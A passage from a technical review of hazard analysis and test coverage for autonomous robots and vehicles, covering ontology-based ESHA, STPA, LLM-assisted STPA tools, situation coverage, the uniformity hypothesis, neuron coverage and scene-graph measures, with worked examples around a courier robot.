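In 2021, Harper and Caleb-Solly responded to these limits by proposing to replace the informal guidewords with categories from a formal ontology, a logically defined classification of what exists and how it is related. The categories would be complete, so that everything fits in one, and disjoint, so that nothing fits in two. Analysts would then no longer enter the same item, such as a staircase, more than once.

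They reviewed several existing ontologies, found none with all the properties they needed, and chose the Unified Foundational Ontology. It divides individual things into those that persist, such as a table, and those that unfold over time, such as a collision. They judged this division incomplete and planned to add two more types from a 1970 philosophy paper. They also wanted rules for parts and wholes, which would help with an object mounted on a van, and for boundaries that exist only by convention. One such boundary is the centre line of a road, which is only paint but affects how drivers behave when they cross it.

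The plan has three layers. The foundation defines the most basic kinds of thing, the middle layer applies them to a field such as system safety or geography, and the top layer covers an application such as driverless cars or assistive robots. Harper and Caleb-Solly expected to complete the foundation, though they called this an informal judgement. They thought gaps might appear from the middle layer onwards, where the abstract types are applied to real places.

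Harper and Caleb-Solly argue that analysts would at least know where the gaps were if their catalogues marked which lists were still open. For example, a catalogue might list grass, mud and water as coverings for a road verge and mark the list as open. The designers of an autonomous courier would not learn about snow from that mark, but they would learn that they needed a rule for unlisted coverings. Harper and Caleb-Solly describe this as turning "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns", which a developer can manage even if it cannot remove them.

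This seems to be a real gain, though it falls short of completeness. The snow belongs in the layers where the researchers expect gaps, as would most of the objects a robot meets. The ontology was also unfinished when they wrote, so they explain why it should help but don't show that analysts who use it find more hazards.

### Things no simulator contains

A computer might run the courier through all 14,400 combinations overnight, but only if someone has already programmed each surface, road user and fault into the simulator. An analyst, by contrast, can add snow to a worksheet by writing one word. The student's list for the care home includes leaking gas, sea air, children playing with the robot, and residents who cannot keep a steady hand on it. Few robot simulators are likely to model all of these, and automated tests would miss any that were left out.

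Manual analysis can also start before there is any software to run, when the design is still easy to change. The analysts' list can then expose gaps in a machine-learning system's training data. Harper and Caleb-Solly expect a system to have gaps in its behaviour if that data leaves out whole types of environment.

If an accident never happens in a simulated test programme, testers may not be able to tell whether it is rare or whether an error in the simulator prevents it. A list of hazards that people compiled separately gives the testers something to check the simulator against.

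### STPA and other methods compared

Researchers have tested some of the many other manual methods more thoroughly than ESHA. The main modern alternative is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson has developed since 2004. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

Analysts using STPA begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, they consider what would happen if the controller did not give the command, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or applied it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for what could cause each unsafe action.

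One of the courier's control actions is "leave the road", which is unsafe if the verge is slippery and people are standing beyond it. The robot might do it anyway because its model of the world contains grass where there is snow. An analyst using STPA can therefore find the snow case by starting from the robot's decision, without assuming that a part has failed, but must still think of a slippery verge. Dogramadzi and colleagues thought the accident model behind STPA might help to identify non-mission interactions and hoped to try it.

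*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and with fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The 21 participants were bachelor's and master's students with some experience of embedded software, randomly divided into three groups of seven. They analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The researchers measured effectiveness by the number of different software safety requirements the students identified, and efficiency by the time they took.

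The students found the three techniques about equally applicable, understandable and easy to use, with no statistically significant differences. The techniques did differ significantly in effectiveness and efficiency. STPA produced a wider range of safety requirements but took more time for analysts with little or no experience.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with a standard aviation safety process on an aircraft wheel brake. STPA identified hazards that the standard process omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. Both studies favour STPA, but Leveson was assessing her own method, and the student study counted requirements without showing which hazards everyone had missed. The systems they analysed also have far more limited surroundings than a courier robot, so the results are weak evidence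 of how well STPA identifies the unexpected things a robot could encounter on a street.

Hassall and colleagues compared four methods with people from the mining industry. They held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine industry participants, on driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and a remotely operated coal processing plant. The methods were:

- HAZID, a facilitated discussion of unwanted events, their causes and their consequences
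- FMECA, the scored version of FMEA
- STPA
- SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience), in which analysts consider how operators might make decisions, for example by following a procedure, copying a colleague or guessing

The timetable allowed 75 minutes for each method. The researchers reported that all four identified similar information, although no workshop produced a complete SAfER analysis. Participants rated each method from 1 to 5:

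| Method | Overall effectiveness | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.70 | 3.63 |

The gap between the best and worst scores for effectiveness is only 0.26 of a point. The researchers have no surveys from after the haul-truck workshop, so the scores come from two workshops with 17 industry participants in total. Each workshop also used the methods in the same order, so participants had already discussed the system twice before they reached SAfER and STPA. Most importantly, the scores measure what participants thought of the methods, and someone can find a discussion useful without noticing what it missed.

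The researchers also measured how far people agreed. If Pᵢ is the share of answers at each of the five ratings, their ratio is

R = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ / ln 5.

The ratio is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all five ratings. If half the group answers 4 and half answers 5, it is about 0.43. STPA had the lowest ratio for effectiveness, meaning the strongest agreement, and the researchers thought it might do better than the other methods in a larger study.

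Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough and suggested combining parts of several. Participants thought HAZID suited a broad survey, while the other methods suited a closer look at equipment failures, control problems or human decisions. Although they knew their industry well, they also said that HAZID depends on people who know a system's past incidents, which makes it hard to use on a new system. The Bristol researchers were also concerned about depending on the team's knowledge.

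### Language models as hazard analysts

If labour limits manual analysis, language models might help by doing some of the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that uses language models to carry out parts of an STPA. The paper reports high accuracy on real analyses that engineers and researchers had built. This kind of test can show that a model does the work human analysts did, but it is less informative about hazards those analysts overlooked, because the hazards are also missing from the reference analyses.

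*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI tools for hazard analysis can fail. A model may cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe", or give a confident verdict with no second opinion and no record of how it was reached. The researchers built a tool with checks against these faults, then used STPA to analyse the tool itself.

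To avoid omissions, their tool creates a blank slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. If a system has 5 controllers with 4 actions each, the four types of unsafe action give 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 slots, and the model must address even the tedious ones that a human team under time pressure might well skip.

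But the model writes the list of controllers and actions freely in an earlier step. If it leaves out a controller, the tool never creates that controller's slots, and the finished table still looks complete. As with ESHA's categories and instances, software can guarantee that every slot has an entry but not that the slots cover the real system.

The results also depended on the models used. When the tool analysed itself, a pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 18 of the 21 principles the researchers had set for its analyses and all 8 for its record-keeping and controls. A weaker pair recovered 12 and 3 respectively. Coverage of these principles had earlier seemed to jump to 100 per cent, but the jump disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under controlled settings. Their main findings concern the tool's consistency and behaviour, and do not include a comparison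 of its list of hazards with a human team's.

A second model can check the first, but agreement between the two proved hard to measure. The tool originally compared identifiers, and reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. Tetteh and colleagues changed it to compare words, dividing the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across both. A score above 0.4 counts as a match. "Robot brakes late" and "courier stops late" share one word out of five and score 0.2, so the tool treats them as different hazards. When they compared meanings instead, the match rates for most parts of the analysis rose by 43 to 61 percentage points.

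Even if several language models agreed about a system's hazards, they could all be wrong. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. That text probably includes a great deal about snow, and a model might suggest snow as a hazard for the courier's verge in seconds. A hazard that nobody has written about would be a harder test, and several models could easily all miss it.

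## Situation coverage: counting the situations a system has been tested in

Situation coverage is the share of a defined set of situations in which engineers have tested a system. If an analyst's worksheet for a courier robot lists "snow on the verge", for example, somebody still has to check whether the robot ever drove onto snow in a test. Alexander and colleagues proposed the measure in 2015, by analogy with code coverage. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) describes the ideal version as the tested proportion of all the situations that the software could conceivably encounter.

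Engineers cannot count every situation a system could encounter, so they pick a few features of its surroundings, such as road layout and traffic, and divide each into types. They count each type or combination of types as one situation and report the percentage that have been tested. That percentage depends on which features and types they chose.

Alexander and colleagues argue that anyone who declares a robot's tests adequate is claiming that the tests included an adequate range of situations, whether or not they counted them. Counting at least lets other people check that claim. They aim for the rigour of MC/DC in aviation software, which falls well short of proof, and they expect developers to combine situation coverage with other criteria.

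### How it differs from other kinds of coverage

Code coverage (which Hawkins and Alexander call system coverage) and requirements coverage both missed the snow, because neither the software nor the requirements included anything about snow. For the same reason, they can miss over-wide vehicles, such as a lorry carrying a small house that sticks out into the next lane.

Scenario coverage comes closer. Testers choose a representative set of scenarios and measure the share they have run. In the form that Alexander and colleagues criticise, each scenario is a fixed sequence of events, such as the courier catching up with the lorry, a gap opening in the oncoming traffic, and the courier pulling out and passing. A situation, as Hawkins and Alexander define it, is a starting state together with rules for how everything in it behaves, so the tester does not fix what happens next. If the courier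 hesitates halfway past the lorry, an oncoming driver may brake or swerve, which may lead to events that no scenario writer planned. Much of the interesting behaviour happens after the robot has left its expected course.

Situation coverage and scenario coverage can be much alike in practice. The method in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) sorts scenarios from real traffic into categories, such as "cut in", and checks whether each category has enough examples with each relevant tag. Like situation coverage, it checks which categories have been filled, but it uses recorded events instead of generated ones. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, measured both types of coverage on a simulated road with pedestrians and found that scenario coverage added nothing to the situation coverage results.

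Researchers have not used these terms consistently either. Tahir and Alexander (2020), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 26 publications and had to infer the criterion for 12 that did not name one. By their count, 12 used requirements coverage, eight used scenario coverage and six used situation coverage.

Situation coverage may also help keep testers from repeating the designers' mistakes, a problem that Knight and Leveson's programmers illustrated. A tester who writes each test by hand has to imagine in advance what could go wrong. Testers define tests much less directly when they list types of road and traffic and let a program combine them. Hawkins and Alexander expect these testers to be less likely to make the same mistakes as the designers, but not to make fewer mistakes overall. For example, a tester could still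 leave snow off the list of road surfaces.

### Fifteen junctions and four road users

Alexander and colleagues work through an example with a simulated self-driving car. Here the courier robot replaces that car, so that the system being tested is easier to tell apart from the other cars.

Their imagined simulator can build roads at any angle and width, with many surfaces and markings, so the number of possible maps is practically infinite. To get a countable set, they consider only which roads meet at a junction and round each road's direction to the nearest of four compass directions. Each direction either has a road or doesn't, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns. One has no roads, and the other 15 are four dead ends, two straight roads, four bends, four T-junctions and one crossroads.

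Rounding loses information. For example, two roads that leave a junction at nearly the same angle become one. In practice, the researchers would want at least eight directions, and possibly 16 to capture the hairpins on country lanes. By the same arithmetic, eight directions give 255 junction shapes and 16 give 65,535.

They then add four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, pedestrians and heavy goods vehicles (HGVs). The courier has to interact with each, meaning it must act, such as by changing course, to avoid breaking a traffic rule or coming too close.

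If testers count junction shapes and kinds of road user separately, they have 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover. They could cover all 19 in 15 encounters, but the courier might meet its only HGV on a straight road. If they require every kind of road user at every junction shape, they have 15 × 4 = 60 combinations, each needing its own encounter. Alexander and colleagues think the 19-item list is probably not much use.

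### A fault that survives all 60 boxes

Suppose the courier's software ignores how long other vehicles are and how widely they turn. The courier approaches a junction from the east, in a country that drives on the left, and wants to turn right. An HGV arrives from the north and turns left, so each vehicle will leave by the road the other came in on. The courier times its turn to match the HGV's, as it would with a car. But the HGV takes longer to clear the junction and its back wheels swing out further, so the courier either hits it or has to make a sudden, risky swerve.

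Testers could tick all 60 boxes without seeing this happen. For example, the box for an HGV at a crossroads covers 144 pairs of routes, because each vehicle can enter by any of four roads and leave by any of the other three, giving it 12 possible routes. Only four of those pairs are the exchange described above, one for each direction the HGV can come from. Even then, the fault may appear only at certain speeds, timings and sizes of junction. A test in which the HGV drives straight on and the courier gives way would tick the box without revealing the fault.

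Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim only that covering the 60 boxes requires testers to run cases with some of the properties needed to reveal the fault, whereas tests with no HGV at any junction could never find it. Adding routes to the criterion would turn one box into 144, and the tests could still miss a fault that depends on another factor, such as speed.

### What is on the map and what happens in the run

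Testers have to decide what counts as covering a situation. Macro coverage concerns the situation as a whole, such as which types of object are on the map and how many there are. Micro coverage concerns the small encounters the robot gets into, such as following another vehicle at a fixed distance or meeting one head-on.

Testers also have to decide when to measure coverage. They can measure it from the starting set-up, before the simulator runs (ahead-of-run coverage), or from what happened during the run (in-run coverage).

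An ahead-of-run measure of the 60 boxes can do little more than tick "HGV at a crossroads" whenever the map has an HGV and a crossroads anywhere on it. A single large map with all 15 shapes and one of each road user would therefore score 100 per cent before the courier moved. An in-run measure ticks the box only if the courier enters the crossroads and has to react to an HGV there.

The starting set-up can sometimes substitute for a micro measure. For example, if a parked car blocks the lane the courier needs, the courier will very probably have to overtake it. For most encounters, though, testers have to observe the run itself. Alexander and colleagues consider in-run measurement generally more powerful, but it takes more work, because the simulator must finish a run before anyone knows whether it filled a new box, and somebody has to program a detector to recognise interactions.

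*WM-Cov* (2026) presents a coverage measure for driving simulations based on what happens during each run. It classifies the record of the run on six dimensions: operational design domain, interaction, risk, behaviour, failure mode, and whether the result is valid as evidence. Two runs with the same starting state can therefore fall into different categories.

A situation coverage score measured during test runs can still mislead. Franco-Vivo stopped each test as soon as a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision, because those were the interesting cases. When there were only a few pedestrians, those with better decision-making reached that point sooner, so their tests ended earlier and generated fewer situations. They therefore scored lower on situation coverage despite being better at producing useful tests.

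Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a situation narrowly, as the configuration before a run starts. Each situation combines one of 12 ways two vehicles can meet at a T-junction with settings for eight conditions, such as fog and road friction, each divided into six levels. Their program counts how often it has used each setting and favours those it has used less often. This definition is convenient because the program can update its counts without interpreting what happens during the run.

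The narrower definition leaves out anything that happens after a run starts. The courier's accident on the snow began on a clear road, and the crash, the swerve and the slide all came later. Under the 2021 definition, a run with snow on the verge would count as a snow test even if the courier never left the tarmac.

### Two tests of a usable criterion

Alexander and colleagues consider a criterion tractable if a tester can calculate a coverage percentage for a given system and set of tests, and if the tests can reach 100 per cent under realistic conditions. Testers commonly call a criterion "intractable" if it meets the first condition but not the second.

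| Criterion | Can testers calculate a percentage? | Can they reach 100 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Every path through a program with loops | No, the number of paths is infinite | No |
| Share of the system's faults found | No, nobody knows how many there are | Nobody could tell |
| Every map of limited size | Yes | No, there are too many |
| The 60 junction boxes | Yes | Yes, if every box is possible |

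The condition in the last row matters because a coverage percentage alone doesn't distinguish rare situations from impossible ones. Hawkins and Alexander used 216 boxes, and their program had typically filled only about 170 after generating and checking 20,000 maps. The remaining boxes might have been rare or impossible. *WM-Cov* counts only "admissible" boxes, which solves the problem if someone can tell which boxes are admissible. If they remove an empty but possible box by mistake, the score goes up and the box is no longer counted as a gap.

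These measures are appealing largely because they are tractable. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) describe a persistent gap between the number of scenarios statistically required for a highly automated vehicle and the number that can be computed. They call situation coverage and combination counting tractable proxies, and consider it an open question what coverage is adequate.

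### Counting combinations

If *B* is the set of boxes and *H* is the set of boxes that the tests hit, then

coverage = |*H* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|,

where the vertical bars mean "the number of items in". Tests that hit 45 of the 60 junction boxes give 45/60, or 75 per cent.

The boxes can represent single values or combinations. N-way coverage requires every combination of values for every group of *N* factors. With *k* factors of *v* values each, the number of boxes is

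|*B*| = C(*k*, *N*) × *vᴺ*,

where C(*k*, *N*) = *k*! / (*N*! (*k* − *N*)!) is the number of ways to choose *N* factors out of *k*. For ten factors with five values each, such as ten features of a street:

| Combinations counted | Calculation | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 10 × 5 | 50 |
| Pairs | 45 × 25 | 1,125 |
| Triples | 120 × 125 | 15,000 |
| All ten factors | 1 × 5¹⁰ | 9,765,625 |

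Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs. Covering all 1,125 pairs therefore takes at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 tests. The real minimum is higher because some pairs inevitably come up more than once, and engineers construct sets of tests called covering arrays to keep the number small. Tahir and Alexander's 2021 program counted each setting separately, which gives 12 + (8 × 6) = 60 boxes. Those settings can be combined in 12 × 6⁸ ways, or just over 20 million.

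The same tests can have very different coverage percentages, depending on what is counted. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives an example with four tests of four yes/no variables. The variables form six pairs, and the tests include all four combinations of values for only two of them, so 33.3 per cent of pairs are fully covered. The six pairs have 24 combinations in total, and the tests include 19, so 79 per cent of combinations are covered. A developer who reports pairwise coverage needs to state which percentage they are using.

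Kuhn and colleagues also describe tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables, most of which have two possible values. The variables have about 2 × 10²⁵ possible combinations of values. Engineers had written 7,489 tests without trying to cover combinations, yet the tests included every combination of values for 82 per cent of the pairs of variables. Testers can calculate this coverage before running the system.

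Pairwise coverage requires few tests because one test is enough to cover a pair of values, whatever values the other factors take. In the ten-factor example, each pair of values, such as snow and a bend, occurs in 5⁸ = 390,625 full combinations. A tester who runs one of them and counts the pair as covered is assuming that the other 390,624 would have had the same result.

### The uniformity hypothesis

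Testing theorists call that assumption the uniformity hypothesis. Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, defines it for a program *P*, a set of inputs *D* and a required property Φ:

(∀*t*₀ ∈ *D*) ( *P* ⊨ Φ(*t*₀) ⇒ (∀*t* ∈ *D*) *P* ⊨ Φ(*t*) )

In words, if the program has the property for any one input in the set, it has it for every input in the set. For the courier, *D* is a box, *t* is a situation in it, and Φ is a safety rule such as "no contact with a person above the set speed". If the hypothesis is true, either every situation in the box is safe or every one is dangerous, so one test is enough to tell which. Alexander and colleagues say, less formally, that the robot will behave the same way in situations the criterion treats as equivalent, or at least will fail in the same way.

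This hypothesis fails for the HGV fault, because the courier passes in some situations in the box and crashes in others. Statement coverage depends on a similar assumption. Passing a test on a wet road shows that *target_speed* is correct on dry roads only if it is correct on both or on neither.

Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, complain that testers usually leave such hypotheses unstated, although the hypotheses account for the gap between passing the tests and being correct. Stronger hypotheses generally allow smaller sets of tests. At the extreme, a tester who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests. Gaudel concludes that nobody should present a set of tests without its hypotheses. A developer who reports 60 boxes out of 60 should therefore state the assumptions behind that figure, including the assumption that the direction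 in which the HGV turns makes no difference.

Chance makes the hypothesis harder to satisfy. A random seed is a number that fixes a series of random choices. Hawkins and Alexander used one seed to create the map and another for decisions during the run, so the same map can lead to different runs, perhaps with a crash in only some of them.

Testers can rely less on uniformity by filling each box more than once. Alexander and colleagues suggest perhaps ten different runs per box. For the HGV fault, if the generator picks routes at the crossroads with equal probability, ten runs have about a 75 per cent chance of missing all four exchanges, and it takes 107 runs to cut that chance below 5 per cent.

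*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a formula for estimating the success rate in each box instead of assuming that one run represents them all. To get within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, testers need

*n* ≥ (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

independent tests. For an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05, and *n* is 738. Sixty boxes would take 44,280 runs. The formula gives that confidence for one box at a time, however. To be 95 per cent sure of all 60 estimates together, testers can divide δ by 60, which raises the total to 93,420 runs.

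Repeated tests replace the uniformity hypothesis with the assumption that the generator produces situations in the proportions found in real operation. The estimated success rate applies to the generator's mix of situations, so if its HGVs turn left less often than real ones do, the courier will look safer than it is.

### Three grounds for believing it

Alexander and colleagues argue that a coverage measure has little value without a theory that makes its uniformity hypothesis at least close to true. They propose that developers could base this theory on past experience, an abstract model of a robot, or a systematic refinement of the environment.

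Past experience means the objects and combinations that have caused trouble for similar systems. Tahir and Alexander used it when they chose to test at T-junctions, citing research that 30 per cent of road accidents happen at intersections. Accident records are a good reason to define a category of situations, but weaker evidence that all the situations in it are alike, because they contain little information about encounters that ended safely. Most of the drivers in such records are also human, and Alexander and colleagues doubt that experience with existing systems will carry over well to autonomous robots, which are neither people nor traditional software.

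Two situations belong in the same box if they have the same significance for an abstract model of how robots in general work. The proposal's example of such a model is the NASA Goddard Agent Architecture, which Dogramadzi and colleagues had used in developing ESHA. Unlike accident records, the model gives a reason to expect a robot to behave alike in both situations, but only if its real software matches the model in the respects that affect that behaviour. In a simple model that tracks objects, a woman pushing a bicycle across a road is one object throughout. Uber's software dropped the record of Herzberg's movement whenever it reclassified her, so two crossings that look identical in the model could have ended differently. Faults are often departures from the intended design, so a model of that design omits them.

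In systematic refinement, analysts divide the environment into very abstract types and split those step by step until they reach concrete things. Hawkins and Alexander suggest building on ESHA's categories. The result is an orderly record of which distinctions the analysts made and where they stopped. But it describes only the environment, and whether "HGV at a crossroads" is a specific enough category depends on the robot's software.

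Gaudel encountered a similar difficulty with ordinary programs. A tester can keep splitting a set of inputs by the cases in the program's specification, and each split weakens the hypothesis the tester has to accept. If the specification defines something in terms of itself, the tester can keep splitting until every input is listed separately, and so has to decide when to stop.

Situations can instead end up being grouped by whatever is convenient. Hawkins and Alexander used 216 boxes, which they made by dividing each of three distances, such as the distance from the robot's starting point to its target, into six levels. They chose these distances mostly for being easy to understand and program, and they call the number of levels arbitrary. Very different maps can share a box, so there is little reason to expect the robot to fail similarly on all the maps in it.

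Developers can also test a criterion by deliberately putting faults into the software and checking whether the tests find them. Alexander and colleagues think such experiments can expose a criterion's limitations but can't show that it is adequate for safety-critical claims.

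## Other coverage measures, from neurons to scene graphs

Situation coverage counts features of the surroundings that testers choose in advance. Other proposed measures count things such as parts of the driving software, the shapes its sensors detect, or the ways a traffic rule can apply. All of them assume that tests they group in the same class will have similar results. One way to check this assumption is to see whether tests with higher coverage find more failures, but several studies report coverage without checking.

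### Neurons and planner settings

Many autonomous systems recognise objects with a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Code coverage reveals little about such a program because it runs much the same lines of code for every image, and its behaviour depends on numbers set during training.

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. In the plain definition that *RobOT* (2021) gives, a test covers a neuron if it pushes the neuron's output above a threshold. If *N* is the set of neurons, *T* the set of tests, *f*(*x*, *n*) the output of neuron *n* on test *x*, and *t* the threshold, then

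neuron coverage = |{*n* ∈ *N* : *f*(*x*, *n*) > *t* for some *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|.

Suppose a network has eight neurons. One photograph activates neurons 1 to 5 and another activates neurons 4 to 7, so together they cover seven of the eight, or 87.5 per cent.

DeepXplore also generates tests. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that DeepXplore searches for inputs that activate more neurons and make several networks behave differently. If two networks built for the same job give different answers, at least one is wrong, so testers can find errors without labelling every image by hand.

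The survey compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, and a high score on either can leave faults undetected. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100 per cent neuron coverage, and reports that unusual behaviour can still appear after that. Scores also vary greatly between networks. In DeepXplore's measurements, a full test set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks.

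Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues examined the link between neuron coverage and failures in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They generated tests that deliberately raised neuron coverage and found that these tests exposed fewer defects and looked less natural. An image that activates an idle neuron need not resemble anything on a road. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) also states that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective. Researchers have since proposed finer versions of neuron coverage, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one that works layer by layer.

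In *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2023) measured the diversity and coverage of the tests themselves. These scores correlated strongly with the number of bugs the tests found in simulated vehicles. Another reason to avoid neuron coverage, according to the paper, is that measuring it requires access to the model and its training data, which testers may not have.

Once a vehicle has recognised what is around it, a motion planner chooses its path. Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty*, point out that existing criteria do not guarantee that tests exercise the different decisions a system can make. They instead count how many of the planner's parameters the tests cover, such as decision thresholds and the weights in its cost function. A scenario covers a parameter if changing its value changes the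 result.

Suppose a courier robot is behind a parked lorry and scores each option as

cost = delay + *w* × closeness,

where *w* is the weight on coming close to other road users. Waiting has a delay of 10 and a closeness of 0. Passing has a delay of 1 and a closeness of 3. If *w* is 2, passing costs 7 and the courier passes. If testers raise *w* to 4, passing costs 13 and the courier waits, so the scenario covers *w*. On an empty road, closeness is 0 for every option and changing *w* makes no difference.

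Simulated runs can differ by chance, so testers have to run both versions repeatedly before they attribute a difference to the parameter. Even then, they learn only that the parameter affects the result in that scenario, not that its value is safe. Like code coverage, the score can reach 100 per cent without a test on snow.

### What the vehicle can sense and reach

*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) measures coverage at the boundary between the vehicle and its surroundings. It starts with what the sensors detect and discards anything the vehicle could not physically reach from its current state. It then approximates the shape of what is left and counts the distinct approximations.

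If testers look two seconds ahead, for example, a courier travelling at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time, so a lorry 60 metres away does not affect the score, even though the courier's sensors can detect it. At 110 km/h the courier covers about 61 metres, so the same lorry does affect the score. Testers might then record the distance to the nearest object in each of five directions and round it to one of four levels, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible shapes. Coarser rounding reduces the computation needed but puts more situations in the same class.

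In tests of two autonomous vehicles in two simulators, the measure's score had a high positive correlation with the number of crashes found. This is direct evidence of a link with failures, but the correlation can partly reflect the number of tests. Running ten times as many tests will usually produce more crashes and more distinct shapes, so comparisons between test sets of the same size are the most informative.

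If the measure uses only shape, it can put two scenes in the same class even though the courier might respond to them very differently. A flat verge covered in snow has the same shape as one covered in grass, and a crouching child may have the same outline as a litter bin.

### Scene graphs

*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) defines a scene graph as a set of nodes, one for each object, joined by edges that represent their spatial relationships. A graph of the second courier's accident might have nodes for the courier, the verge and a child, with edges for "on" and "ahead of".

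*S3C* (2024) uses scene graphs to measure how well a set of sensor data covers the situations that matter. Two images with the same graph count as one, even if the cars are different colours. The aim is to separate inputs that lead to different behaviour, which earlier measures did poorly, and to describe gaps in coverage in terms that driving experts understand.

The number of distinct graphs depends on how much detail they contain. In *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues describe a program that produces scene graphs from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and lets users set how precise the graphs are. If the graphs record only that a pedestrian is "near", a pedestrian at 11 metres and one at 15 metres produce the same graph. Smaller distance bands separate the two but create more classes for tests to cover.

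*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) uses graphs to compare simulated traffic with real traffic. Each node is a road user, with its type, speed and lane. Edges show whether one road user is following another, travelling beside it in the same direction, or coming the other way. The program leaves out redundant edges, so in a line of three cars it connects the first to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third.

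The researchers defined 18 common patterns, such as a vehicle cutting in, and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 CARLA scenes. The patterns covered 62 per cent of nodes overall, so many road users fitted none of them. The search also revealed gaps in the simulation:

| Pattern | Share of real scenes | Share of CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
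| Opposing traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |

Covering the patterns was not enough to make the simulation realistic. Even when a pattern appeared in both sets, CARLA had few examples of it at some common speeds, such as 12 to 15 metres per second for a vehicle beside the one being followed.

To avoid depending on the 18 patterns, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to turn each graph into 192 numbers. During training, the program made two slightly altered copies of each graph by changing speeds and distances and dropping some edges. The network learned to give the two copies similar numbers and other graphs different ones. Testers can look for groups of real scenes whose numbers are not close to those of any simulated scene. Neither approach includes a test of whether filling the gaps exposes more failures.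 Comparing simulated scenes with ordinary traffic also cannot reveal a hazard that the recording cars never encountered.

### What simulated pedestrians do

Coverage can also describe how the other actors in a test behave. Besides situation coverage, Franco-Vivo measured how many different actions simulated pedestrians took in response to their surroundings. The study used a straight, 99-metre two-lane road and six kinds of pedestrian. Some moved at random, some crossed when the car came close, and others planned ahead or learned from earlier runs.

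With one pedestrian per test, random movement produced interesting tests (those with a collision the car could still avoid) 3.8 per cent of the time, and the pedestrian that learned produced them 16 per cent of the time. With five pedestrians, the rates were 22.8 per cent for random movement and 40.2 per cent for learning. Yet the random pedestrians had by far the highest action coverage.

The Franco-Vivo study shows that high coverage can accompany few interesting tests. This may be because a pedestrian who turns back and forth on the pavement performs many different actions without testing the car. The study left out whether the car passed or failed, so it does not show how coverage or interesting tests relate to failures.

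### Sorting scenes with a smaller model

Once testers have a list of situations, someone has to identify which ones each recording contains. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) automated this for 68 types of traffic conflict taken from a study of human drivers. In one type, a driver swerves round an object in the road and comes into conflict with another vehicle going the same way.

A large vision-language model, which can process images and text, was trained on 8,000 of 10,000 labelled scenes from a fleet of autonomous vehicles. It then labelled another 80,000 scenes. A much smaller model, SCOUT, learned to predict the labels from features that the vehicle's own perception software had already computed.

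| Labeller | Time per scene | Time for 90,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10–15 minutes | 15,000–22,500 hours |
| Large model | 69.4 seconds | 1,735 hours |
| SCOUT | 7.3 seconds | 182.5 hours |

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported conflicts that are real) and recall (the share of real conflicts that the model reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

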